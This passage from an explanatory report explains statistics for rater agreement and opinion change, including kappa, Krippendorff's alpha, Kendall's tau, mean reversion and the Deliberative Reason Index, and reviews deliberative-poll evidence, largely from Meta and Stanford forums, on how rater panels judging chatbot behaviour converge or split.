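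Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Kappa is negative if the raters match less often than chance would predict.

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) includes a small dataset in which Meg and Owen label ten items 0 or 1. They match on six, so observed agreement $P_o$ is 0.6. Meg uses the label 1 twice and Owen uses it four times. If they labeled at random at those rates, both would choose 1 on 8% of items (0.2 × 0.4) and both would choose 0 on 48% (0.8 × 0.6). Chance agreement $P_e$ is therefore 0.56, barely below their actual agreement, and kappa is 0.04/0.44, or 0.09.

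*Krippendorff's alpha* can handle any number of raters, missing ratings and several kinds of scale. It starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn from the whole pool, regardless of item. For categories, a mismatch counts as 1 and a match as 0. Numerical scores usually use the squared difference, so a 1 against a 9 counts 64 times as much as a 4 against a 5. Meg and Owen's alpha is 0.095. For two raters with complete data, alpha and kappa are close but not equivalent, contrary to James, because kappa calculates chance agreement from each rater's own label frequencies, while alpha pools everyone's labels.

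The choice of scale, ordered or unordered, can matter more than the choice of statistic. In *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff et al., 2026), four graduate students labelled 40 statements as opposing, neutral towards or supporting a proposal. Alpha was 0.56 with the labels treated as ordered, so that "oppose" against "support" counted as a larger disagreement than "oppose" against "neutral". A multi-rater kappa, which ignores the order, was 0.40 on the same labels. The 95% confidence interval for alpha ran from 0.37 to 0.71, and most deliberating panels will discuss fewer than 40 items, so their intervals are likely to be wider.

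### When one label dominates

Kappa and alpha can be very low even when raters usually agree. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists judged whether comments in peer reviews were correct. They agreed on 84.7% of the comments by human reviewers, yet kappa was 0.12. Agreement on comments by AI reviewers was similar, at 87.6%, but kappa was higher, at 0.47.

By its formula, a kappa of 0.12 implies chance agreement of about 83%, as expected if each scientist called roughly 90% of the comments correct. Agreement could therefore exceed chance by at most about 17 percentage points. The low kappa also means that the few comments each scientist thought wrong were mostly different ones. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.81 for the same labels.

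Safety ratings are often lopsided in this way. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) therefore reports the raw percentage of matches beside alpha. An organiser should report both, along with how often raters used each label, so that readers can tell real inconsistency from a side effect of the formula.

### When low agreement is a fault

Even trained experts who share a rubric can disagree, apparently on principle. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. On one of the rubric's eight factors, alpha was −0.203, so the psychiatrists' scores for the same reply differed more than scores picked at random from different replies. They disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm, and least about replies on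 ADHD. In interviews, they described different clinical approaches, which the researchers sum up as putting safety first, keeping the person engaged and taking account of culture.

Some of the disagreement was about strictness, as some psychiatrists consistently scored up to 1.69 points lower than others on a five-point scale. If one rater scores every reply 1.5 points lower than another, alpha falls even though both rank the replies in the same order and, as James points out, their scores correlate perfectly. High correlation with low alpha therefore suggests different thresholds, while low values of both suggest different criteria or careless rating.

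Interviews are also weaker evidence than they seem. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) note that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision and may supply a justification afterwards. They instead infer each rater's rule from the labels alone. Software records which of 483 safety-related concepts, such as ammunition, appear in each text, then fits a simple model that predicts one rater's labels from those concepts. These models predicted the labels of LLM raters with more than 80% accuracy. Comparing two raters' models shows which concepts lead only one of them to call a text unsafe.

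The method probably needs more labels per rater than most deliberating panels collect. It also can't fully separate ambiguity from values. Oesterling and colleagues doubt that anyone can, because clarifying a vague policy often means choosing whose values prevail.

The number of raters also limits the diagnosis. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) analyses hate-speech labels from three raters per post, and acknowledges that a two-to-one split could reflect either a different threshold for offence or one person misreading the post. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reports low agreement, an alpha of 0.25, for choices between chatbot replies. That is within the normal range for subjective tasks, so an organiser who gets 0.25 on a value question has no particular reason to suspect carelessness.

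### How ratings move between rounds

Alpha can fall after a discussion even when the raters have moved closer together, so the change in alpha is not a reliable measure of convergence. Suppose two raters score one answer 2 and 4, and another answer 6 and 8. After talking, they score the first answer 4.5 and 5.5, and the second 5.5 and 6.5. The gap between the raters has halved on both answers, but alpha has fallen from 0.70 to 0.25, because the two answers now have similar scores and $D_e$ has shrunk proportionally more than $D_o$. Parisi and colleagues used the change in alpha as their main measure of consensus in the charity study, but sensibly also reported simpler measures of distance.

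Examining each output separately is safer, and Goyal and colleagues use three measures to do so. Let $y_i$ be rater $i$'s first rating, $z_i$ the second, and $\Delta_i = z_i - y_i$ the change.

*Change in variance* measures convergence. Variance is the sum of squared distances from the mean, divided by one less than the number of raters:

$$\text{Var}(y) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2 \qquad \text{change} = \frac{\text{Var}(z) - \text{Var}(y)}{\text{Var}(y)} \times 100\%$$

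*Kendall's tau* measures opinion mixing, which is change in who stands higher or lower than whom. A pair of raters is concordant if the one who gave the higher rating before the discussion also gave the higher rating afterwards, and discordant if they swapped. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

A tau of 1 means no rater changed places, and lower values mean more reordering. Tau here compares two orderings of the raters, though researchers more often use it to compare how two raters order a set of outputs.

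*Mean reversion* is the correlation between first ratings and changes, with the sign flipped:

$$\text{MR} = -\text{corr}(y, \Delta)$$

It is high if people who started high came down and people who started low went up.

Suppose six raters score, from 0 to 10, whether a chatbot should be able to give the answer about the missed tablet. The table shows their first ratings and two possible outcomes, one from discussion X and one from discussion Y.

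| Rater | First rating | After X | After Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 5.5 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 4.5 | 6 |
| D | 6 | 5.5 | 4 |
| E | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| F | 9 | 7 | 4.5 |
| **Variance** | 8.4 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| **Tau** | | 1 | 0.2 |
| **Mean reversion** | | 1 | 0.89 |

The mean is 5 throughout, and variance falls by 75% in both cases. X and Y end with the same six numbers, held by different raters. All 15 pairs of raters keep their order after X, but after Y, 9 pairs keep it and 6 swap, so tau for Y is (9 − 6)/15, or 0.2.

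### What X and Y suggest

In X, everybody moved exactly halfway to the mean. They could have been conforming, compromising to finish the meeting, or responding to a good reason. For example, if the pharmacist explained that the risk depends on the drug, raters with strong views in either direction might all become less sure, and those with the strongest views would move furthest.

In Y, raters A and F moved past each other, while B and E didn't move. Goyal and colleagues suggest that this kind of reshuffling may mean people engaged with the arguments instead of drifting towards the middle. Careless second ratings would also reshuffle the order, and about 36% of random shuffles of six people preserve the original order at least as well as Y does. Mean reversion doesn't distinguish engagement from carelessness either, because second ratings that were unrelated to the first, but had half their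 standard deviation, would also give a value of about 0.89 in a large group.

So neither pattern proves that members changed their ratings because of the reasons they heard. The organiser can check whether the reasons F wrote down after the discussion include something another member said. A stronger test is to show members of some panels only each other's ratings, and members of other panels both the ratings and the reasons. If ratings change equally in both kinds of panel, the reasons probably added little.

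### A control group that only rates twice

Ratings change when people rate again, even if nobody influences them. Someone who gave an unusually high score by chance will tend to give a lower one next time, which looks like moderation. Goyal and colleagues point out that if both ratings were independent random picks from the scale, mean reversion would still be $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71.

Their data include a control group of 6,101 people who answered the same survey twice without any briefing or discussion. The group was part of the larger of two online events that Stanford researchers ran with Meta. Variance still fell on 69 of 71 questions, with a median fall of 6.8%. The median tau was only 0.30, which means about 35% of pairs changed order (with ties broken at random). Median mean reversion was 0.58.

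Against that background, Y's tau of 0.2 would be unremarkable. X would be surprising, because six people kept their exact order even though rating again normally changes it. The useful measure is therefore the change among people who deliberated minus the change among people who only rated twice. The organiser should assign people to the two conditions at random and leave the same interval between ratings, so that news or second thoughts affect both groups equally.

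To isolate the effect of discussion, a control group also has to match the deliberating group in everything else. In the Stanford events, participants who deliberated also read briefing materials and heard from experts, so the comparison measures the combined effect of all three. Panels of language models need a control too. In 660 of the 1,980 runs in *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026), the models answered the survey twice with no discussion in between.

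### Why second ratings should be private

If members announce their second ratings aloud, the organiser can't tell whether they were persuaded or are just being polite. A nurse who still thinks the tablet answer is too risky might say "6" because everyone else has and the meeting is running late. In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2024) collected opinions privately before and after group discussions, and argue that this left people with no social reward for conforming.

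Rating privately doesn't remove all pressure to agree. The nurse may still conclude that five colleagues can't all be wrong, without having heard a convincing reason. The organiser can also reintroduce pressure by rewarding agreement, as happened in the charity study. If the panel has to vote in public, its members should submit private ratings first, so that comparing the two shows how much they adjust what they say in front of others.

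### Counting groups instead of people

Members of a panel hear the same arguments, so their second ratings aren't independent evidence of what discussion does. If one persuasive pharmacist moves five colleagues, that counts as one event. Parisi and colleagues therefore treated the 675 people in their larger study as 225 groups. Under their sample-size formula, a study needs 264 groups, or 792 people, to reliably detect a small effect of 0.19 standard deviations. They recruited 796 people but had to exclude every group in which somebody dropped out. An organiser with one panel of six has a single group, however many answers it rates, and so can describe what happened on that panel but can't estimate what discussion usually does.

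Pooling people from different groups can also make conformity look like opinion mixing. Suppose the members of group 1 start at 2, 4 and 9, those of group 2 start at 1, 3 and 5, and everyone moves halfway to their own group's mean. Group 1 ends at 3.5, 4.5 and 7, and group 2 at 2, 3 and 4. Tau is 1 within each group but 0.73 across all six people, because two pairs from different groups have swapped order. Goyal and colleagues calculated tau across all participants in an event, so some of the extra mixing they found after deliberation could come from groups moving towards different averages.

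### The Deliberative Reason Index

Variance, tau and mean reversion don't measure why raters hold their positions. Niemeyer and colleagues developed the *Deliberative Reason Index* (DRI) for citizens' juries and similar forums. It takes reasons into account by measuring whether people who agree on the considerations also agree on what to do.

1. **Rate considerations.** Each member says how far they agree with 20 to 40 statements, such as "A worried user who gets no answer may take a double dose."
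2. **Rank preferences.** Each member ranks a few options. For the tablet question these might be to answer, answer with a warning, ask which drug it is, refer the user to a pharmacist, or refuse.
3. **Compare every pair.** For members $i$ and $j$, $c_{ij}$ is the correlation between their ratings of the considerations and $p_{ij}$ the correlation between their rankings of the options.
4. **Average the gaps.** In Flechtner's version of the formula,

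$$\text{DRI} = 1 - 2 \times \text{average of } |c_{ij} - p_{ij}| \text{ over all pairs}$$

A score of 1 means that agreement on considerations and agreement on preferences match for every pair. Niemeyer and colleagues treat a score near 0 as roughly what random answers would produce. Here is an invented panel of three:

| Pair | Considerations | Preferences | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist and patient | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
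| Pharmacist and nurse | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Patient and nurse | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.7 |

The average gap is 0.3, so the DRI is 0.4. The pharmacist and the nurse disagree about almost everything, but this hardly lowers the score, because their different preferences fit their different views of the problem. The disagreement between the patient and the nurse does lower it, because they see the problem somewhat similarly but want opposite things. A panel can therefore stay split and still score well, which makes the index better suited to value questions than a measure of agreement is.

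Niemeyer and colleagues argue that conformity can't easily explain a rise in the DRI. People who go along with the group would agree on the options without agreeing on the considerations, which would widen the gap between the two. They concede that conformity on both would raise the score, but reply that pairs who still disagreed after deliberating also became more consistent. In one of their studies, in Uppsala, Sweden, the DRI rose in both deliberating groups but not in a control group that only answered the survey twice.

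This is reasonable evidence against simple conformity. However, a member who picks an option first and then adjusts the considerations to justify it raises the DRI as much as one who weighs the considerations first and then picks an option. The organiser should therefore also report separately how much members' answers changed on the considerations and on the options.

The result also depends on the list of statements. According to *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025), the survey must include every participant's considerations and preferences. If the nurse's main worry is missing, the nurse will look inconsistent. Chance can also affect the score, because a panel of six has only 15 pairs. *deliberr* (Kreia Umbelino and Veri, 2026), a software package for calculating the index, includes a test for this. By default, the test rearranges the data at random 10,000 times and counts how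 often the score is at least as high as the real one.

Few panels could respond to 30 statements about each of 100 chatbot answers, so the index is more practical for the policy behind the answers, such as when a chatbot should answer questions about missed medicines.

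## When groups converge and when they split on value questions

Researchers have two competing expectations about how discussion changes opinions, and experiments support both. The first is that people who already lean the same way will talk each other into more extreme positions, and the second is that a mixed group with a moderator and good information will form more considered views, whether or not its members end up closer together. An organiser therefore needs to know which conditions produce each result.

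### Like-minded groups

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the idea of *group polarization* in *The Law of Group Polarization* (2002). In group polarization, discussion moves a group's average position further in the direction the group already leaned. Sunstein gave two main explanations. Members mostly hear arguments for the side the group already favors, and they adjust their positions to fit in because they care what the others think of them.

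Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, tested how discussion changes political views with 63 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Participants discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in ten groups, each drawn from a single city. They recorded their views privately before and after. On all three issues, the Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Opinions within the groups became more alike, while the gap between the cities grew.

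Groups can converge and polarize at the same time. Suppose two panels of three people rate a chatbot reply from 0 (never allow) to 10 (always allow).

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Panel 1 | 2, 4, 6 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Panel 2 | 4, 6, 8 | 7, 7, 7 |
| Variance within each panel | 4 | 0 |
| Variance across all six people | 4.4 | 4.8 |

Ratings converge completely within each panel, but disagreement increases slightly when the ratings are pooled. If a developer runs only Panel 1, its unanimous 3 reflects who was on the panel more than it reflects the reply.

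A developer can create a like-minded panel by accident, either by screening raters for agreement with the designers, as InstructGPT's researchers did, or by filling every seat from the same safety team.

However, a group is sometimes right to shift to a more extreme position. Suppose four members each think the answer about the missed blood-pressure tablet is slightly too risky, each for a different reason. They can sensibly become more confident after hearing all four reasons. If they all had the same reason, they learned only that others agree. The organiser can tell these cases apart by counting the distinct reasons members wrote beside their blind ratings.

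### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed *deliberative polling* to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had time to learn about and discuss it. Fishkin directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which has run several of these polls about AI with Meta. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla et al., 2024) describes the October 2023 poll, and Goyal and colleagues give further details of the online procedure.

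1. **Survey and recruit.** A polling firm surveys a sample of the population and asks who would like to take part. The organisers randomly assign these people to deliberate or to a control group that only answers the survey twice.
2. **Brief.** Participants receive arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee checks these materials for balance.
3. **Discuss.** People join video rooms of about 5 to 12, with members assigned at random. Software manages a queue, limits each turn to 45 seconds, encourages quiet members and steps in if someone is abusive. The group votes on when to move to the next proposal.
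4. **Question experts.** Each room writes and ranks questions, which a panel of experts with competing views answers in a joint session.
5. **Survey again.** Everyone answers the original questions a second time.

Raters in a room never have to agree on a verdict, which removes one reason to compromise. Random assignment also makes it unlikely that a room will contain only people who think alike, unless the whole population thinks alike.

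The method is less representative than it sounds, because most people don't take part. In 2023, the polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and about a third said they were interested in taking part. Of those invited to deliberate, 39% did, while 74% of the control group completed both surveys. Those who spent a weekend deliberating may therefore have been more curious or open-minded than the controls, despite random assignment. YouGov adjusted the results for characteristics such as age, gender and education, but this can't correct for differences in curiosity.

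### Agreeing on what the dispute is about

A group can make progress on a value question without agreeing on the answer. One kind of progress is coming to see the options as lying along the same line, as voters do when they place parties from left to right. List, Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, used data from deliberative polls to test whether this happens.

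Preferences are *single-peaked* if the options can be arranged in one order, shared by everyone, so that each person likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction. Suppose three people rank what a chatbot should do about the missed tablet.

| | First ranking | Second ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | answer, ask which drug, refuse | answer, ask which drug, refuse |
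| Pharmacist | ask which drug, refuse, answer | ask which drug, refuse, answer |
| Physician | refuse, answer, ask which drug | refuse, ask which drug, answer |

The first rankings produce a cycle. One majority prefers answering to asking, another prefers asking to refusing, and a third prefers refusing to answering, so no option beats both of the others. The physician initially put asking last, thinking that a question about the drug would make the chatbot look more competent than it is. Suppose the discussion persuades the physician that asking is at least safer than answering straight away. All three rankings now fit a line from "answer" through "ask" to "refuse", and asking beats each alternative by two votes to one, although nobody has changed their first choice.

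List and colleagues measured the largest share of people whose rankings fit one common line. In the example here, that share rises from two of the three people to all three. In the deliberative polls, it generally increased after deliberation, and it increased more on issues that had received less public attention and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Agreement on the answer did not generally increase, so it doesn't explain the change.

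For a rater panel, this makes rankings of several options more informative than a single score. A panel that scored only "answer" would miss the physician's change of mind about asking, and would look hopelessly divided even though a majority supports a compromise.

### Moral questions in groups of three

Groups sometimes agree on an answer to a moral question. In *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, Navajas and colleagues (2019) asked more than 3,000 people in live audiences to rate how acceptable a controversial action was in several scenarios. The participants then formed groups of three and tried to agree on a rating.

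Groups that reached agreement often included people who held extreme views without much confidence and one person who was confident in a moderate view. The researchers call moderates like this "confident grays" and found that they had the most influence on the group's rating. They seem to have acted as mediators.

This is a correlation, since the researchers didn't assign people to be confident or moderate. The task also asked for a common number, which three people can reach by compromise without being convinced. Still, the result suggests asking members how sure they are when they give their blind ratings, which takes little extra effort. A member who gives a 5 out of 10 may not know the answer or may be certain that it depends on the drug, and the member who is certain has more to contribute.

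### Disagreement in two large forums

Goyal and colleagues analysed two Meta forums, which provide the most detailed comparison of people who deliberated with people who answered the questions twice without deliberating. The 2022 forum covered 32 countries and was about bullying and harassment in the metaverse, including whether software should record video or detect abusive speech in virtual spaces. The 2023 forum covered four countries and was about how AI chatbots should behave. Participants answered on a scale from 0 to 10.

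| | 2022: deliberated | 2022: control | 2023: deliberated | 2023: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6,342 | 6,101 | 1,529 | 1,094 |
| Questions | 71 | 71 | 44 | 44 |
| Variance rose | 39% of questions | 3% | 9% | 2% |
| Median change in variance | −4.0% | −6.8% | −9.3% | −5.8% |
| Median tau (lower means more reordering) | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| Median mean reversion | 0.591 | 0.582 | 0.564 | 0.526 |

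Deliberation increased disagreement on some questions and reduced it on others. The control groups, who answered twice without deliberating, converged slightly on nearly every question. Among people who deliberated, the change in disagreement varied much more across questions, with a standard deviation of 10.1 percentage points in the 2022 forum, compared with 3.4 among controls. Relative to controls, deliberation typically left opinions slightly more spread out in the 2022 forum (a median difference of 4.0 points across questions) and slightly less spread out in the 2023 forum (1.7 points).

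*People who deliberated changed places slightly more often than the control group.* Their tau was lower on 97% of questions in 2022 and 93% in 2023, so the effect is very consistent, but it is small. In 2022, about 38% of pairs of people changed order after deliberating, compared with 35% in the control group. In 2023, the figures were 34% and 31%. Most of the reordering therefore happens without any deliberation.

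*Extreme views softened a little.* On 63% of questions in 2022 and 86% in 2023, mean reversion was higher among those who deliberated, but the typical difference was only 0.02 in 2022 and 0.05 in 2023.

The 39% figure counts any rise in variance, however small, and Goyal and colleagues measured variance across everyone in a forum rather than within each room. As the two imaginary panels showed, the members of every room could have converged while the rooms moved apart. The result is good evidence that deliberation doesn't reliably reduce disagreement in a population, but it doesn't show how often the people in a single room split.

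The analysis also leaves out anyone who answered "no opinion" in either survey. In 2022, the share of "no opinion" answers fell from 7.3% to 3.3% among people who deliberated, compared with a fall from 9.4% to 7.6% among controls. Some people therefore formed an opinion during the event, but the variance figures can't show whether they sided with the majority or against it.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on the issue, the arguments people hear and their initial opinions. This is plausible, but they didn't test which kinds of question produced more disagreement. The two forums differed in topic, year and number of countries, so the gap between 39% and 9% doesn't show the effect of topic alone.

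Earlier research is just as divided. Caluwaerts and colleagues' 2023 review of 80 papers, cited by Goyal and colleagues, found a roughly even split between studies in which deliberation increased polarization and studies in which it reduced it. A count of papers gives little indication of how large the effects are. Researchers also disagree on what polarization means, and one survey of the concept gives nine definitions.

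### Which arguments went with a change of opinion

A third event let Goyal and colleagues link what people heard to how their opinions changed. In 2021, 617 people connected with 38 US colleges and universities discussed eight proposals, such as electing the president by national popular vote and a wealth tax. Language models scored 6,232 statements from 116 rooms on three things:

- *Support* for the proposal, from 0 (against) through 1 (neutral) to 2 (in favour).
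- *Justification*, from 1 to 5, meaning whether the speaker backed up the point with examples or anecdotes.
- *Novelty*, from 1 to 5, meaning whether the statement introduced new ideas, perspectives or solutions.

The researchers averaged the scores for each proposal in each room and used them to predict how far the room's average opinion moved. They controlled for the room's initial opinion, the number of statements and the proposal. At average novelty, the relation between support and opinion change is

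$$\text{shift for each point of support} = 1.60 + 0.47J$$

Here $J$ is how far the room's justification score was above average. In rooms with average justification, the model predicts that opinion will move 0.80 points further towards the proposal on the ten-point scale if statements leaned in favour (1.5) than if they were neutral on balance (1.0). In rooms where justification is one point above average, the predicted difference is 1.04 points.

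The pattern also held for people who said nothing about a proposal, on average 28% of a room. This matters because speakers might have been announcing a change of mind they had already made. Among silent members, each point of support went with a shift of 1.19 points, and good justification again strengthened the relation.

This doesn't establish that justified arguments caused the change. The event had no control group, and everyone read the briefing materials between the two surveys. If a briefing made one proposal look good, it could have led people in a room to speak in its favour and also led others, who stayed silent, to vote for it. Controlling for the proposal removes any effect that was the same in every room, but not effects that differed between rooms.

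Goyal and colleagues found no sign that novelty strengthened the relation, and concluded that facilitators should encourage people to justify their views rather than introduce new information. The evidence for this contrast is weak, because the estimate for novelty is −0.12 with a 95% interval from about −0.69 to 0.45, so the data can't rule out an effect nearly as large as the estimate for justification. The advice would also be risky on a panel with a pharmacist, who helps the others largely by giving them information they lack.

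The definition of justification also calls for caution, because a supporting anecdote such as "My uncle took two tablets and was fine" could earn a high score. Vivid examples may persuade people whether or not they are typical, so a facilitator who asks for examples should also ask how common they are.

### What the public concluded about chatbots

The Meta forums also show where informed members of the public agree about AI behaviour. Meta sponsors these Community Forums, and designs and runs them with Stanford's lab. The 2023 forum also involved the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that began as a unit of the British government. Meta chose the four countries. The figures below, from Chang and colleagues, are the percentages in favour of each proposal before and after deliberation. They are not adjusted for any change in the control group.

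| An AI chatbot should | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations, even if the user isn't informed | 42 → 30 | 34 → 25 | 45 → 38 | 44 → 34 |
| Be as humanlike as possible, if the user is informed | 53 → 63 | 53 → 58 | 46 → 62 | 47 → 52 |
| Be able to give responses that some people find offensive, if users are informed | 56 → 50 | 41 → 42 | 48 → 51 | 45 → 51 |
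| Be available for any use, including romantic relationships, if users are informed | 38 → 38 | 26 → 37 | 30 → 37 | 37 → 37 |

Participants largely agreed on transparency and control. Support for using past conversations without telling the user fell in all four countries. After deliberating, between 78% and 88% of participants supported using them if users were told and could see and delete their history. Among Americans, support was 34% without disclosure, 75% with disclosure, and 78% with disclosure, access and deletion.

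If panel members split over whether to allow an answer, the organiser can use this pattern by asking each side what condition would change its mind. Some members who reject the tablet answer might accept one that first asks for the drug's name. Asking may reveal that members' values conflict less than their yes-or-no answers suggested, though it doesn't make those values more alike.

Other disagreements remained after both the discussion and the added condition. After deliberating, about 37% of people in each country would let informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots, while 43% to 51% were opposed. In Germany, support rose by 11.5 percentage points, opposition stayed at about 50%, and the combined share of people who were undecided or in the middle fell by 12 points. The overall figures don't show how individuals changed their answers, but deliberation seems to have added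 supporters without reducing the number of opponents.

Opinion in different countries could also move in opposite directions. When Chang and colleagues asked more generally whether chatbots should be humanlike, support in Spain rose from 38% to 54%, while in Germany the share who said "not humanlike" rose from 37% to 45%. Participants in each country deliberated separately in their own language, so either national culture or the course of the discussions could explain the difference.

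In October 2024, Meta and Stanford repeated the exercise with 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. According to Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, participants supported AI agents (systems that can act on a user's behalf) that remember earlier conversations, provided users are informed and have control. They also preferred agents adapted to their culture or region over standardised ones. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* reports that they favoured humanlike agents that respond to emotional cues. German and American participants were divided about humanlike chatbots in 2023, but the countries and the wording both differ, so this is not evidence that opinion changed over time.

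### The forums of November 2025

Meta and Stanford held another forum in November 2025, on AI glasses that can record what the wearer sees. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports the results for 319 American participants, who considered three ways for the glasses to decide what to capture.

| Proposal | Oppose | Support | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| The glasses always process the surroundings and decide alone | 55% → 73% | 18% → 16% | 13% → 4% |
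| The glasses decide, but ask permission before capturing | 29% → 33% | 41% → 46% | 15% → 4% |
| The glasses capture only when the user tells them to | 9% → 3% | 73% → 86% | 10% → 2% |

Participants moved towards agreement on the first and third proposals. On the second, both camps grew as people made up their minds, but the average rating hardly changed (5.57 before and 5.61 after, out of 10), so an organiser looking only at the average would miss the shift.

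Opinion also depended on the setting. Support for having no rules about the glasses in public fell from 36% to 24%. Participants remained divided over private settings such as the home, with 45% in favour of having no rules and 41% against. The share who wanted workplaces and schools to set their own rules rose from 63% to 80%.

In the same month, 503 people in the United States and India took part in an industry-wide forum on AI agents, which Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab convened with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. The lab's *People Shaping AI* says academics and non-profit organisations, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing materials, and some of them also answered participants' questions. The announcement calls the companies partners but doesn't say who paid for the forum.

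Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to these riskier uses if the agent protected privacy or needed the user's approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of guessing. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* gives the example of inferring a person's preferences from their location or language. Neither account gives percentages from before and after deliberation, so they show what participants tended to favour but not how large the remaining minorities were.

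### Does the sponsor influence the result?

Meta sponsors forums about its own products, so it has an interest in their outcome. Meta says it sets the agenda, develops the educational materials with Stanford and outside experts, and decides how to use the results. In all ten national samples from Meta's 2023 to 2025 forums, the share of people who said AI had a positive impact on their lives rose after deliberation, by 1 to 12 percentage points.

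This could mean that the materials were too favourable, or that people worried less once they understood the technology. Participants did learn about it. Chang and colleagues report that in 2023, the share who knew what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate" rose by 16 to 21 percentage points in Germany, Spain and the US, and by 7 points in Brazil. Participants also became more critical of some practices companies might want to use. Opposition to using past conversations without telling the user rose by 11 to 16 points across the four countries.

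The events therefore did more than advertise AI. But a sponsor can also influence a forum by leaving questions out, and a balanced briefing on the chosen proposals can't correct that. People who discuss how a chatbot should use personal data may never consider whether the company should collect it. Developers who run their own rater panels face the same problem on a smaller scale. They could let members add an option or a criterion before the blind rating.

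In Coyne's terms, the forums provide evidence about informed public opinion. They have little authority, because the companies can ignore them, though Meta credits its metaverse forum with a direct role in the launch of "mute assist", a form of automatic speech detection for virtual worlds.

### Conditions that favour each outcome

Four conditions help explain why some groups converge and others split, though researchers have rarely varied just one of them at a time.

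| Condition | Favours convergence | Favours a lasting split |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | Members lean the same way, or a confident moderate can mediate | Members hold opposing views with confidence |
| Moderation | The moderator steers the group towards shared wording | The moderator protects dissenters' speaking time and asks for no verdict |
| Type of question | A missing fact or an added condition would satisfy both sides | Each option sacrifices something that one side values highly |
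| Pressure to agree | Rewards, a deadline or a joint verdict | Private ratings with no reward for agreement |

*Composition* has the clearest evidence, at least for like-minded groups. But a deliberative poll differs from the Colorado experiment not only in mixing people with different opinions but also in adding briefings, experts and a moderator, so comparing the two can't show which of these prevents polarization.

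The evidence about moderation alone is weaker. In the charity study by Parisi and colleagues, AI facilitators didn't significantly increase consensus, though there was little room for it to rise. Stanford's software mainly manages speaking turns, rather than summarising opinions or drafting a compromise. Organisers shouldn't expect that a moderator who ensures everyone can speak will also bring opinions closer together.

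The *type of question* affects whether a group converges. Some apparent value questions contain a factual dispute, which the pharmacist can settle, and others offer too few options. Once the organiser has dealt with both problems, the remaining disagreement is more likely to be about values. This fits Dalkey's remark that people's statements of their own values converge very little after feedback, and it fits the lasting divisions over offensive jokes and chatbot romance.

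Pressure to agree can make raters converge without persuading them, so a split is easier to interpret than agreement. If raters disagree despite this pressure, their disagreement is probably sincere.

### From policies to single outputs

People in the forums gave their views on general policies, whereas most rater panels judge individual replies. Agreement on a policy doesn't guarantee agreement on how to apply it. After deliberating in 2023, 67% of American participants thought chatbots should be inoffensive by default, and 51% thought they should be able to give potentially offensive responses if users are informed. At least 18% must have agreed with both. These views are compatible, but people who hold both could still disagree about whether a particular joke is acceptable. The three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues used the same rubric and still scored the same replies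 very differently.

People might also find it easier to agree about a specific reply. Someone who opposes medical advice from chatbots in general may be imagining a dangerous answer, and may not object to the one about the missed tablet. The forums can't show which effect is more common.

Participants in the 2023 forum spent a weekend on 38 proposals, with briefings and expert panels. A group of raters that discusses each chatbot answer for five minutes has much less opportunity to learn, so its members' views may change less, or the changes may depend more on who speaks first.

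Panel size makes the biggest practical difference. A rise in variance was informative in the 2022 forum because thousands of people answered each question. In a panel of six, chance has a large effect on the spread of ratings. If ratings roughly follow a bell curve and the true variance falls by 7%, the measured variance will still rise nearly half the time. A wider spread on one answer is therefore not enough to show that discussion divided the panel, and organisers should look for a pattern across many answers and several panels.

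An organiser could test whether agreement on a policy also produces agreement on individual answers. Several panels first rate a proposed policy, such as "The chatbot should ask which drug the user takes before giving advice about a missed dose", along with 20 sample answers. Half of the panels then discuss the policy without seeing the answers again, while the other half do an unrelated task. Everyone then rates both the policy and the answers again. If the discussion brings people closer together on the policy but not on the answers, the developer still needs raters to judge individual answers. If it brings them closer together on both, a few well-run discussions about policy could replace many discussions about single answers.

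## Combining the ratings into a verdict or a training signal

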